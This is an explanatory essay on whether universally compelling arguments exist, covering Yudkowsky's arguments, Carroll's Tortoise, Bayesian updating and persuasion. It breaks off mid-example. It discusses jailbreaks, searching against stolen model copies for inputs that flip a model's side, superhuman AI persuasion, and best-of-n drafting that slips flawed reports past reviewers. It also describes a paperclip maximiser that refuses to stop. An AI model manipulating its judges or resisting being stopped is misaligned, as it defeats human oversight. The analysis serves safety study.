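# Are there universally compelling arguments, and can language models find them by search?

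## What would it mean for an argument to be universally compelling?

A universally compelling argument is one that would convince every mind that understood it. Philosophers have long hoped for such arguments, usually as proofs that God exists, that there is a world outside the mind, or that morality binds everyone. Writers on artificial intelligence came to the question later, for two different reasons. Some wanted to know whether any sufficiently intelligent machine would have to reach the same moral conclusions as people. Eliezer Yudkowsky denied this in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008). Others feared a machine that could write an irresistible text for any conclusion its owner chose.

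People who disagree about whether universally compelling arguments exist are often answering different questions. They may differ over what "compelling" means, whom "universally" includes, which conclusions they have in mind, or how long the conviction has to last.

### Valid, sound, justified and compelling

In logic, an argument is a set of premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the premises could not all be true while the conclusion was false. A valid argument can still have false premises and a false conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of an argument that every toaster can travel through time, because every toaster is made of gold and anything made of gold can travel through time. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true. Whether an argument is valid or sound does not depend on who reads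 it.

Whether an argument justifies someone in believing its conclusion does depend on what else that person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) gives the example of Ted, who checks the weather app on his phone one freezing morning, sees −30°C, and concludes that he has never been out in anything colder. His belief about the record is justified by his belief about today's temperature, which is justified by the reading on his phone. Suppose the app is broken and it is really −12°C. Ted's argument is unsound, but he is still justified in believing its conclusion because he had no reason to distrust the phone, while a friend who knew about the fault would not be.

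A compelling argument is a text that makes a given reader accept its conclusion, whether or not the argument is valid or its premises are true. Whether it succeeds depends on the reader's psychology, so a reader may believe a forged weather report and remain unconvinced by a correct proof.

An argument may justify its conclusion and still fail to persuade the people it is aimed at. The standard example is G. E. Moore's proof of an external world: here is one hand, here is another, so there are things outside the mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology*, some of Moore's defenders hold that the proof can justify its conclusion but cannot resolve doubt. To resolve doubt, an argument would have to justify its conclusion even for someone who began by rejecting it or suspending judgment, and someone who doubts the external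 world will also doubt that the hands exist.

In 1970, the philosopher George Mavrodes defined "cogent" and "convincing" relative to a person, according to Wainwright (2012) in *Assessing Ontological Arguments*. An argument is cogent for someone if it is sound and they know it is sound. It is convincing for them if they also know each premise without having to infer it from the conclusion. "Convincing" in this sense is stricter than "compelling", since a fallacy can easily compel people but can't be convincing. Wainwright applies the idea to the ontological argument, which sets out to prove God's existence from the concept of God. He believes some versions are sound, but grants that Alvin Plantinga's version has little value for convincing nonbelievers, because they can reject one of its premises and usually do.

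Wainwright also calls an argument probative if all rational or properly disposed people *ought* to find it cogent or convincing, whether or not they do. Much of the disagreement over universal arguments comes from confusing what people ought to accept with what they actually accept. A mathematician who calls Euclid's proof of the infinity of primes universally compelling probably means that it is probative, which would remain true even if a badly built computer rejected it. Yudkowsky was talking about what minds actually accept, so both can be right. An experimenter can test only claims about actual acceptance, by showing texts to readers and counting how many accept them.

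### One text for every reader, or a text for each

Let S(a, m, c) be the probability that mind m accepts conclusion c after reading text a. We use a probability because the same person might respond differently on another day. The influence of a text is the difference S(a, m, c) − S(a₀, m, c), where a₀ is a neutral text or no text. We subtract the second term because a high probability alone doesn't show persuasion; most readers will accept that Paris is in France whatever they have just read. Experimenters estimate the average difference by comparing people who read the text with a control group, and they call the result, usually given in percentage points, the persuasive effect.

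Now choose a threshold t, and say that a text "works" on a reader if S is at least t. Two claims sound alike:

- One text works on every reader: ∃a ∀m S(a, m, c) ≥ t.
- Every reader has some text that works: ∀m ∃a S(a, m, c) ≥ t.

If one argument compels every mind, then for every mind there is an argument that compels it. The reverse does not follow, because different minds may need different arguments, just as every lock in a building may have a key without one key opening them all.

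An invented example shows the gap. A town council wants three residents to accept that an old bridge should close, and it has four texts to choose from. Each cell gives the probability that the resident accepts the claim after reading the text.

| Text | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of crack measurements | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Story of a collapse elsewhere | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
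| Letter from the mayor | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Leaflet combining all three | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the measurements work on Ana, the story on Ben and the letter on Chloe, so the second claim holds. No row reaches 0.9 in all three columns, so the first claim fails. If the council can write to each resident separately, it succeeds 95 percent of the time. If it must send everyone the same text, its best choice is the leaflet, which succeeds 65 percent of the time. Combining the three texts does not produce one that works on everyone, perhaps because Ana trusts the measurements less when a politician's letter comes with them.

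In general, max over a of min over m of S(a, m, c) never exceeds min over m of max over a of S(a, m, c). In the table, the first quantity is 0.60, the leaflet's result with Chloe, and the second is 0.95.

The threshold also matters. At t = 0.6 the leaflet works on everyone, so the council could truthfully announce a universal argument. A *master key* is one text that gets a chosen response from nearly every member of a stated group of readers. Anyone who claims to have one should state the group, the threshold and how many members it fails on. A *reader-specific text* works on one reader or model and need not work on others. It may be just as useful as a master key to somebody who knows the reader well or has a copy of the reader to practise on.

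### Which readers, which conclusion, and for how long

The widest group is all possible minds, which includes every physical system that could process a text, even systems built to reject it. Rational minds follow the rules of logic and probability, though they may start from different opinions. People share a brain design and much of their experience. Copies of a single language model are identical, so a text that works on one works on the rest, apart from chance, and there is no difference between having one text for all of them and having a text for each. A proof that no argument compels all possible minds settles little about the other groups, because there may be an argument that some conceivable mind would reject and no human would.

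If nearly everyone who follows Euclid's proof accepts it, no harm is done, since its conclusion is true. A method that produces a compelling text for *any* conclusion would be troubling, because it would work equally well for c and not-c. An onlooker who saw the reader accept c would then learn which text the reader had been given, but not whether c was true. People who rely on a reader's verdict therefore need to measure whether compelling texts are easier to find for true conclusions than for false ones, and by how much.

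Persuasion also varies in strength and duration. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes proposed some concrete standards, including one for "highly competent persuasion". An experimenter warns a person that they are about to talk to an AI that may lie to them and can fake realistic video. The person then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI meets the standard if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it above other sources of information and continues to do so for the next few days.

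Barnes's two "moderate" standards allow much more time. A companion meets one if, after some months, it influences a person's opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. An assistant meets the other if it is so reliable on everyday matters that the person takes its advice where they cannot check the answer, and lets it filter their news.

An effect that lasts a few days can be enough because, as Barnes points out, it need not be permanent if the person comes back before it wears off. A reader who accepts the conclusion at issue here, that this system is the one to trust, will also go on to accept many other conclusions on the system's word.

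### Language models and search

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. To write, the program draws one of these words or pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The starting text is called the prompt, and it may contain a question, instructions or whole documents. Since the draws are usually random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Developers first fit the model to an enormous body of writing, then train it further to give useful answers and refuse dangerous requests.

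A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a language model answer requests it was trained to refuse. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, a teaching page from the University of Texas, quotes the engineer Shreya Rajpal describing a prompt that looks normal except for some special characters that jailbreak the model. In the notation above, a is the prompt, m is the model and the "conclusion" is compliance. The special characters aren't an argument, but they show that a text can produce a chosen response without offering a reason.

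A *reward model* is a model trained to score outputs. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then use its scores to train another model or to select among that model's outputs. A reward model can therefore serve as a *surrogate*, a model that stands in for the real reader while someone tests candidate texts.

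*Search* means generating many candidate texts, scoring each by its effect on a reader or a surrogate for one, and keeping the best. Every search has a generator, a scorer and a budget, which is the number of candidates it can try. The generator might be a language model instructed to write arguments, or a program that swaps characters at random.

The simplest version is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. If each candidate independently has probability p of working, the chance that at least one of n works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 2 percent, this chance is 18 percent with ten candidates and 87 percent with a hundred. A model that rarely writes a persuasive argument can therefore usually produce one in a hundred attempts, but selecting it requires a score that reliably identifies which candidate works.

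Both conditions are hard to meet. If the generator never produces a text that works, p is zero and a larger search budget doesn't help. If the scorer makes mistakes, search will tend to select the candidates it overrates. A text optimised against a surrogate is useful only if it *transfers*, meaning that it also succeeds on readers or models it was not optimised against.

Human scorers are expensive. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations in which paid participants talk to an AI and then report their opinions, or about $3.33 a conversation. These reports would be flawed data, because what people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe or what they will act on a month later. People also remember earlier versions of an argument, which changes how they respond to later ones, whereas a searcher can reset a copy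 of a language model before showing it each version.

### Who raised the worry, and why it matters for supervision

The computer engineer Wei Dai gave an early description of the extreme case, in a passage quoted at the start of *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Dai imagines a user entering any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and then "the system will give you the most convincing arguments for it". He thought that once such a system existed, nobody could join a discussion without risking their values.

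Dai also gave a reason to expect attack to be easier than defence. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target now agrees, but a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Even an AI that was sincerely trying to help a person work out their values might come up with moral arguments that were wrong and extremely persuasive. People have some protection because they can check an intuition against explicit reasoning and notice when the two disagree. Dai expected this check to work much of the time against other people, but doubted that it would work against much stronger optimisation.

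Kokotajlo was less alarmed. He expected persuasion tools and defences against them to improve gradually together, leaving public reasoning somewhat worse off. His epigraphs include a reply to Dai from Benquo, who asks whether most people already live in the world Dai feared, where they ignore clever arguments and look for signs that the speaker is a friend. If so, the danger would come less from better arguments than Dai feared, and more from better imitations of friendship. Kokotajlo also imagined an input that could make its target switch sides in a conflict. He presumed that it would not work on humans but thought it might work on AIs, because an attacker could steal a copy and experiment on it with massive computing power.

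Barnes, drawing heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, argued that persuasion suits machine learning unusually well because the task is short and feedback is plentiful. But she also argued that there should be few easy tricks left to find, because our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being easy to manipulate. In 2021 she gave highly competent persuasion a 15 percent chance of arriving at least a year before AI capable of long-term strategic planning, and each of the moderate kinds a 30 percent chance, though she called these numbers "very made-up". She thought the whole threat was perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from more standard failures to align AI with human intentions.

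Barnes sees the difficulty of getting a system to explain correctly, when it could merely persuade, as a special case of the alignment problem. If developers reward a model whenever customers like its answers, the training favours answers that people want to hear, even though nobody set out to build a persuader.

The same difficulty faces anyone who supervises AI by reading what it writes. They are acting as a *judge*, a person or model that reads arguments or answers and decides whether to accept them. A judge who could check every claim directly would not need the argument. In practice, the judge reads a report, a summary or a defence of some code, and approves it or sends it back. If developers train on those approvals, or generate many drafts and submit the one most likely to pass, they are running a search with S(a, m, c) as the score and the judge as m.

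Suppose a careful reviewer catches 98 percent of flawed reports, and a model writes a hundred drafts for a task it cannot do properly, so that every draft is flawed. If the drafts are independent and a good surrogate for the reviewer picks which one to submit, the best-of-n formula applies unchanged, and a flawed report gets through 87 percent of the time. The reviewer is as careful as before, and a test on unselected reports would still show an error rate of 2 percent.

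## Could any argument convince every possible mind?

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky argues that no argument could convince every possible mind. The question mattered to him in practice because some people hoped that programmers could leave moral principles out of an artificial intelligence and let it work them out for itself. Yudkowsky argues that the program is the mind, with no reasonable core behind it to review the code and override its mistakes. He blames the hope on picturing such a core, a ghost in the machine that a good enough argument would only have to reach.

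He supports this with two arguments that he doesn't distinguish. The first, which is much weaker, relies on the number of possible minds, and the second relies on constructing a particular mind.

### Counting minds

Yudkowsky had set out the counting argument a day earlier, in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). With its steps separated, it goes like this:

1. Consider only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. There are roughly 2 to the trillionth power of them.
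2. A single exception makes a claim of the form "all minds do X" false, so any such claim has that many chances to be false.
3. "Argument A convinces all minds" is a claim of this form.
4. So there is very probably a mind that A does not convince.

The number of minds in the first step, N, has about 300 billion digits. Suppose each mind had a small chance ε of rejecting A, independently of the rest. The chance that they all accept it is (1 − ε)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−εN). Even if ε were one divided by a number with a million digits, the chance that they all accept A would be effectively zero.

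But ε might be exactly zero, and then the size of N makes no difference. A commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* gave the example of the numbers from one to a trillion. "All of these numbers are positive" has a trillion chances to be false, but it is true because none of them is less than one. Similarly, every mind in Yudkowsky's set takes a trillion bits or fewer to specify. That generalisation has as many chances to be false as the one about argument A, but it is true by the set's definition.

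Counting shows that a randomly chosen claim about all minds is probably false, but people who believe in a universal argument haven't chosen their claim at random. Similarly, nearly all prime numbers are odd, but that is no reason to doubt that 2 is an even prime. It's also unclear whether Yudkowsky was counting only minds. A trillion bits can describe many things that aren't minds, and another commenter suspected that real minds are very rare among the descriptions.

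In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky says that "almost any kind of logically consistent property you care to imagine" belongs to some possible mind. Someone who believes in universally compelling arguments can accept this and still claim that, for some argument A, understanding A and rejecting it is logically inconsistent. Counting possible minds can't settle whether that claim is true.

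### The little grey man

Yudkowsky's other argument starts with a single mind. Suppose a machine reads argument A and accepts it. The machine is a physical system, so its acceptance is a physical event, such as a transistor outputting +3 volts at time T. Suppose someone then builds a second machine just like the first, but with a tiny trapdoor under that transistor. At time T, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which means refusal. This breaks no law of physics, since the builders put the grey man there. For A to convince the second machine as well, a little blue woman whom nobody built would have to appear from nowhere and strangle him. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments, it is a property of minds".

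For any text a and any mind m for which S(a, m, c) is high, the construction produces a mind m′ for which S(a, m′, c) is zero. This refutes the claim that a single text works on every reader. A more thorough grey man, who reverses the machine's assent to c no matter what it has just read, also refutes the weaker claim that for every reader there is some text that works.

This argument is better than the first because nobody can easily say that the second machine failed to understand A. It processed A exactly as the first machine did until time T.

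A natural objection is that the second machine never rejected anything. A commenter described an upload, a copy of a person's mind running on a computer, wired to a small voice-recognition device. When someone asks whether the sky is blue, the device resets the upload to the state it was once in after hearing the question "is the sky green". The combined system gives the wrong answer, but the commenter would call the upload a mind and the device something outside it. The grey man looks like the same kind of device. If so, the argument could still have persuaded the mind, just as lawyers have still persuaded a juror whose ballot a clerk swaps before the count.

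A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that the grey man could interfere earlier, when the machine evaluates A's second premise, or that the machine could be built without him and wired from the start to give that premise no weight. At some point in this series of changes, most people will start describing the mind as stubborn rather than hijacked, although every version is equally mechanical. So the complaint succeeds against the trapdoor as Yudkowsky described it, but not against many other machines that reject A.

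One could still deny that such machines are minds. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by this reply, because people can always say that whatever thinks differently from them is "by definition" not a mind. One commenter objected that he was using "mind" for something like any computable function, when the word ought to mean a program that controls an agent with goals in the real world. That restriction is fair, and it may rule out some very odd machines. But if the definition of a mind, or of understanding, already includes accepting A, then A convinces every mind only because the definition excludes anything that doesn't accept it.

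### A reader who grants every premise

A reader can also hold out against a proof without any tampering. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), took two steps and a conclusion from the first proposition in Euclid's geometry:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

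The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept that Z follows, and he challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, the statement that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down, and asks why he must now accept Z. Achilles answers that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants this too, as another statement, D. When Achilles says that logic now forces the Tortoise to accept Z, the Tortoise has him write that down as E. Some months later the notebook holds a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

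The Tortoise never applies *modus ponens*, the rule that lets a reasoner go from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". Achilles keeps adding the rule as a premise, but that only gives the Tortoise another sentence to agree with. However many sentences the notebook contains, the reader still has to do the inferring. The philosopher Peter Winch makes this point in a passage quoted on Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, saying that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

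According to Abeles and Moktefi's (2017) introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, logicians had answered Carroll's previous puzzle immediately, but this one drew no reply in his lifetime. Philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

The Tortoise may not accept everything he says he accepts. Suppose someone agrees that if it is Sunday the shop is shut, and that it is Sunday, but still has no idea whether the shop is shut. We would suspect that this person doesn't understand the word "if". Perhaps part of understanding a conditional is being ready to use it, in which case nobody who accepts A and B could fully understand and accept C but fail to accept Z. Modus ponens would then be about as close to universally compelling as any form of argument could be. But it would still depend on the reader's readiness to use the conditional, and it would not convince a reader who follows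 the logic but rejects A or B.

The effect of evidence also depends on the mind that receives it. Two minds can both obey the rules of probability and make opposite forecasts from the same draws if they started with different opinions. Yudkowsky adds that stripping a mind of every assumption, in the hope of finding a perfectly neutral philosopher, would leave something that can't reason at all, like a rock.

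### Minds that have to get by in the world

Many readers thought Yudkowsky had refuted a view that nobody holds. One commenter on *No Universally Compelling Arguments* asked who had ever denied that irrational minds are possible, and said the view worth attacking was that some arguments would convince any sufficiently rational mind. Another replied that few people would say their arguments ought to convince absolutely anyone, but that most people argue as if they believed this.

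The word "rational" is ambiguous, so it may be better to begin with minds that can function in a world like ours. A creature that believes the ice is too thin to bear its weight, wants to stay dry, and therefore walks out onto the ice will not survive long. Several commenters argued along these lines. One said that a mind that must look after itself faces restrictions, and that a society of minds competing for resources faces more, so sufficiently intelligent machines might differ from one another less than people do. Another, writing after the advances in machine learning, added that a general AI needs an accurate model of the world to do its tasks, so it will tend to believe that the sky is blue if it has plenty of evidence for it.

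This seems right for beliefs that the world tests often, but less convincing for the rest. A mind could trade, build and navigate very well even if no argument could change its view on one question that never affects its success. It might even gain from being immovable, as a salesman may sell more if he can't see what is wrong with the product.

The restriction helps even less with arguments about what to pursue. A standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To do this well, it needs to understand physics and economics and predict how people will behave. It can learn that people think its plans are wrong, and why. When somebody gives it a moral argument for stopping, it works out whether stopping would lead to more paperclips, finds that it would not, and carries on. The AI is still functioning properly when it does this. The example illustrates what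 writers on AI call the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters disagreed, arguing that ethics is a way of organising agents so that the whole group performs well, and that an AI that murdered people would lose whatever it gained from having them around. That gives the paperclip maker a reason not to murder people, but only as long as they are worth more to it alive. A machine strong enough to manage without them would no longer have that reason.

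A more modest version of the hope Yudkowsky was attacking survives. Nobody will build an AI by drawing a mind at random from all the possible ones. As another commenter pointed out, programmers will presumably give it assumptions and ways of arguing that they find acceptable, and the result might be quite open to their moral arguments. But that openness would be the programmers' doing, and they might fail to produce it. When someone proposed telling an AI what people think about right and wrong and letting it figure out who is correct, Yudkowsky asked what code would make that judgment and where the code would come from.

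### Does the lack of a universal argument make morality arbitrary?

Chris Hallquist, a writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in 2013 that Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't by itself refute moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, though people sometimes cite it as a refutation. His reason was that the conclusion also covers mathematics and science. Some possible minds reject modus ponens. Others expect that whatever has happened often will stop happening, and when told that this policy has always failed, they take its failures as a reason to expect success. Another possible mind could study all the geological evidence and still believe that the Earth is a few thousand years old, but hardly anyone infers from this that the Earth's age is a matter of opinion.

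Yudkowsky concluded that validity and objectivity must come from something other than an argument that convinces every physically possible mind.

Still, a moral sceptic can raise the same objection about a smaller group, the minds that reason well and collect enough evidence. These minds would probably all arrive at something like relativity and quantum mechanics. The paperclip maker could be one of them and still care nothing for human life. If so, physics has arguments that would convince every capable mind, and morality does not. Hallquist's comparison with geology doesn't remove this difference. A moral realist can reply that the difference is harmless, because the truth of a claim doesn't depend on who would accept it. Or the realist can deny the difference and say that moral reasons bind every rational agent.

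Most statements about what someone ought to do depend on what that person wants. For example, you ought to leave now if you want to catch the train. Immanuel Kant held that one principle, the categorical imperative, does not depend on wants. It requires everyone to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Kantians say that every rational agent is committed to this conclusion, so anyone who rejects it holds inconsistent beliefs. They don't predict that everyone who hears the argument will agree. In Wainwright's vocabulary, the argument would be probative. The grey man does not undermine an argument of that kind, because he changes what a machine accepts but not what it ought to accept.

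Much of the Kantian case rests on an analogy with evidence. If evidence gives one person a reason to believe a conclusion, it gives the same reason to anyone else with exactly the same evidence. Kantians say that reasons for action work similarly. If one person's reason to keep a promise doesn't depend on what that person wants, then everyone in the same position has that reason. A critic can accept all of this and still deny that any reasons for action are independent of what people want or value.

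Sharon Street is a critic of this sort. She holds that people's reasons depend on the values they start from, and she tests this idea on "ideally coherent eccentrics", her term for imaginary people with bizarre values who make no mistakes by their own standards. One example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a hedonist who cares about his own pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would book an agonising operation for Tuesday to avoid a mildly painful one on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational, but Street defended the man in a 2009 paper.

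This man's psychology is harder to describe than it looks. Suppose his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets the booking. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a philosopher's reply to Street, repeats her observation that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict, with the earlier ones plotting to make sure that the Tuesday self suffers. If he is coherent, it is in a strange way. Suppose instead that he stays indifferent all through Tuesday. That removes the conflict, but if he doesn't mind the pain while he is having it, one may wonder in what sense it is agony. The details that make him more consistent also make his choice less shocking.

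Whichever description is best, he is a problem for anyone who wants an argument that compels all rational agents. If his values are consistent, nobody can use his own premises to show that he is wrong. Parfit could have said that the man was mistaken about what matters, but proving it to him would have required a premise that the man rejects. A Kantian has to find a contradiction hidden in the man's values, and no attempt to derive morality from consistency alone has won general agreement among philosophers.

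### Does every mind have a text that breaks it?

Perhaps the opposite claim has better prospects. No text convinces every mind, but every mind might have some text that wrecks it.

A story in Hofstadter's dialogue *Contracrostipunctus*, from his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), seems to support this. The Crab buys a record player after the salesman assures him that it can reproduce any sound. The Tortoise gets the design from the manufacturer, works out which sounds would shake the machine to pieces, and records them as a song called "I Cannot Be Played on Record Player 1". When the Crab plays it, the machine shatters. He buys a more expensive model, and the Tortoise studies that design too and brings a second record, which shatters the new machine.

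The trick works on any machine that can reproduce every sound, as the salesman promised, because those sounds include the vibrations that destroy it. A machine that can't reproduce those vibrations has a sound it can't play, so neither kind is what Hofstadter calls a Perfect phonograph. He is illustrating Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, leaves some arithmetical statement that it can neither prove nor refute. Gödel built such a statement from the system's own rules, much as the Tortoise builds each record from a phonograph's design.

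The Tortoise needed the plans of each machine and had to compose a new song for it, so each record is specific to one machine. Even if the analogy with minds were perfect, it would show that every mind has some text that breaks it, not that one text breaks every mind. Breaking a mind is also different from persuading it, just as shattering a machine is different from making it play a tune of the Tortoise's choosing.

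The analogy is imperfect because the Crab's record player was sold as able to reproduce any sound, but a mind doesn't have to respond to every text. Achilles suggests that the Crab buy a low-fidelity player that can't produce the fatal sounds. The Tortoise objects that this would defeat the purpose, which is true for the Crab because he wants to hear everything. The extreme case of an unresponsive mind is a program that prints the number 3 whatever anyone types. S(a, m, c) is then the same for every text a, so every text has zero influence, and the Tortoise couldn't find one that works however long he studied the program.

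Even if a program that ignores its input doesn't count as a mind, responding to input is not enough to make a reader vulnerable. A pocket calculator responds to every key, but a working one will not answer 5 to 2 + 2, whatever calculations came before. If a reader takes in only the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions, it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and its builder can test them all. Hofstadter's proof depends on a machine that can play everything, including an exact description of its own destruction. People are already low-fidelity players, because they forget what they read, get bored and stop reading.

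The Crab's last idea is a record player that protects itself. Record Player Omega uses a camera to scan each record before playing it and a small computer to predict the effect. If the record is dangerous, the machine rebuilds its playing parts in a form that the record can't harm. Achilles supposes that this must have ended the Tortoise's tricks. The Tortoise finds this curious and asks whether he knows Gödel's theorem. The Tortoise has some reason for confidence, because the camera and the computer also have to process the record. Unless they are much simpler than the player they guard, the Crab may only have given the Tortoise another part to attack. The Crab could make them simpler, but the player would then reject some harmless records, and it would be safest if it rejected every record.

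## How far can words move a perfectly rational listener?

In economics and statistics, a perfectly rational listener holds every belief as a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability the listener gave the claim before seeing E, and P(H | E) is the *posterior*, the probability afterwards. Odds are often easier to work with. The posterior odds on H equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H). Suppose a judge gives a 30 percent probability that a defendant is guilty, or odds of 3 to 7. The judge then hears testimony that is three times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if the defendant is innocent. The odds become 9 to 7, and the probability rises to 56 percent.

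A perfectly rational listener can't refuse a conclusion the way the machine with the little grey man inside can. But two such listeners can hear the same words and end up with very different beliefs.

### Two reasoners and a barrel

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky imagines a barrel of red and white balls from which someone has drawn four red balls and one white. One reasoner puts the probability that the next ball is red at 5/7 and another puts it at 2/7, even though both have followed Bayes' rule.

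The first reasoner assumed that each ball is red with some fixed probability, and that every value of this probability was equally likely at the start. That prior leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which Zabell (1989) derives. After r red balls in m draws, the probability that the next is red is (r + 1)/(m + 2), which here is 5/7.

A sensible person could also arrive at 2/7, though Yudkowsky suggests that the second reasoner's prior may be less "reasonable". Suppose the second reasoner watched somebody put exactly six red and six white balls into the barrel, and nobody put drawn balls back. After the draws, two red and five white balls remain.

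A prior includes both a starting probability and a plan for learning from every possible sequence of observations, as Yudkowsky explains in *Priors as Mathematical Objects*. Bayes' rule only carries out that plan. For example, three people might all give the first ball drawn from an urn a 50 percent chance of being red. If it is red, someone who knows that the urn held five balls of each colour lowers the probability for the next ball to 4/9. Someone using Laplace's rule raises it to 2/3. Someone who thinks a fair coin decided the colour of each ball keeps it at 1/2, whatever is drawn.

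A commenter on that essay programmed a contrarian rule that subtracts Laplace's answer from one. After four red balls and one white, this rule also gives red a 2/7 chance. After 800 red balls in a thousand draws, Laplace's rule gives red an 80 percent chance on the next draw and the contrarian rule gives it 20 percent. Someone who follows the contrarian rule still doesn't break the laws of probability.

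### When shared evidence brings people together

In 1962, the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about when such differences disappear. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for everything they might ever observe. P is *absolutely continuous* with respect to Q if every event with zero probability under Q also has zero probability under P. If this condition holds and the two people watch the same endless stream of data, the first person assigns probability one to their forecasts merging, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any future event shrinks towards zero. If Q is also absolutely continuous with respect to P, both people assign probability one to this.

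QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, illustrates this with a skeptic who at first gives a coin an 11 percent chance of landing heads and an optimist who gives it 89 percent. Neither rules out any probability of heads between zero and one. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time, their forecasts for the next flip were only about one percentage point apart after 600 flips. Their forecasts for the coin's longer future converged much more slowly. After the same 600 flips, there was still some future event on which they differed by 23 points, down from 99 at the start.

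Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the theorem as applying to agents who are rational "and not too opinionated". But people can fail this condition without being obviously dogmatic. Laplace's rule and the contrarian rule both give every finite run of balls a positive probability. However, the contrarian rule gives probability one to the share of red balls settling at one half in the long run, while Laplace's rule gives that outcome probability zero. If red keeps coming up 80 percent of the time, the forecast for red will stay at about 80 percent under Laplace's rule and about 20 percent under the contrarian rule forever.

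Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that rationality doesn't require absolute continuity. When there are enough possible events, every prior has to give some of them zero probability, and no principle determines which ones everyone should choose.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about a finite amount of evidence, which is all anyone ever gets. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in which the same true report pushes two rational people further apart. Two polling experts are forecasting an election with four candidates, two from each party. The first expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. Both then learn which candidate won each party's primary. The first expert considers the first party's nominee the weaker of its two candidates, and lowers the party's chance to 1/3. The second considers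 the same nominee the strongest candidate in the race, and raises the party's chance to 2/3.

The same text may not persuade every listener, even if they are all perfectly rational. To persuade them, a speaker needs to know their priors, including how they will interpret what they hear.

### Nobody can expect to be persuaded

Rational listeners do share one restriction. Before hearing the evidence, a listener has some probability of seeing E and some probability of not seeing it, and the laws of probability require that

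P(H) = P(H | E) P(E) + P(H | not E) P(not E).

The right-hand side is the average of the listener's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely the listener thinks each one is, and it must equal the listener's present belief. Yudkowsky calls this *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that name. His example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The courts took a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches try to appear virtuous. If a good life raises the probability that a woman is a witch, a wicked life must lower it. If a court expects to become surer of her guilt whatever it discovers, it should already be surer.

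A rational listener expects no net change in their own belief, but a speaker who knows more can expect to shift it. In an example from *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a listener gives a hypothesis a 50 percent probability. The evidence will move the listener to 60 percent on average if the hypothesis is true, and to 40 percent if it is false. The listener considers both cases equally likely, and so expects to stay at 50 percent on average. A speaker who knows that the hypothesis is true expects a gain of ten percentage points.

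*Information Validates the Prior* shows something similar for speakers who merely have a different opinion from their listener. Under certain conditions, Anne expects a more informative experiment to bring Bob's estimate closer to hers. She may be wrong, and Bob may expect the same experiment to bring her estimate closer to his.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A listener whose average belief can't change may still change what they do. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, initially puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, and will convict if it reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the result fully and honestly. The judge knows the prosecutor's aim,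 the choice of investigation and the reporting rule.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, the judge convicts 30 percent of the time. The prosecutor does best with a test that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/7 of innocent defendants. Out of a hundred cases, it gives these results:

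| | Test points to guilt | Test points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

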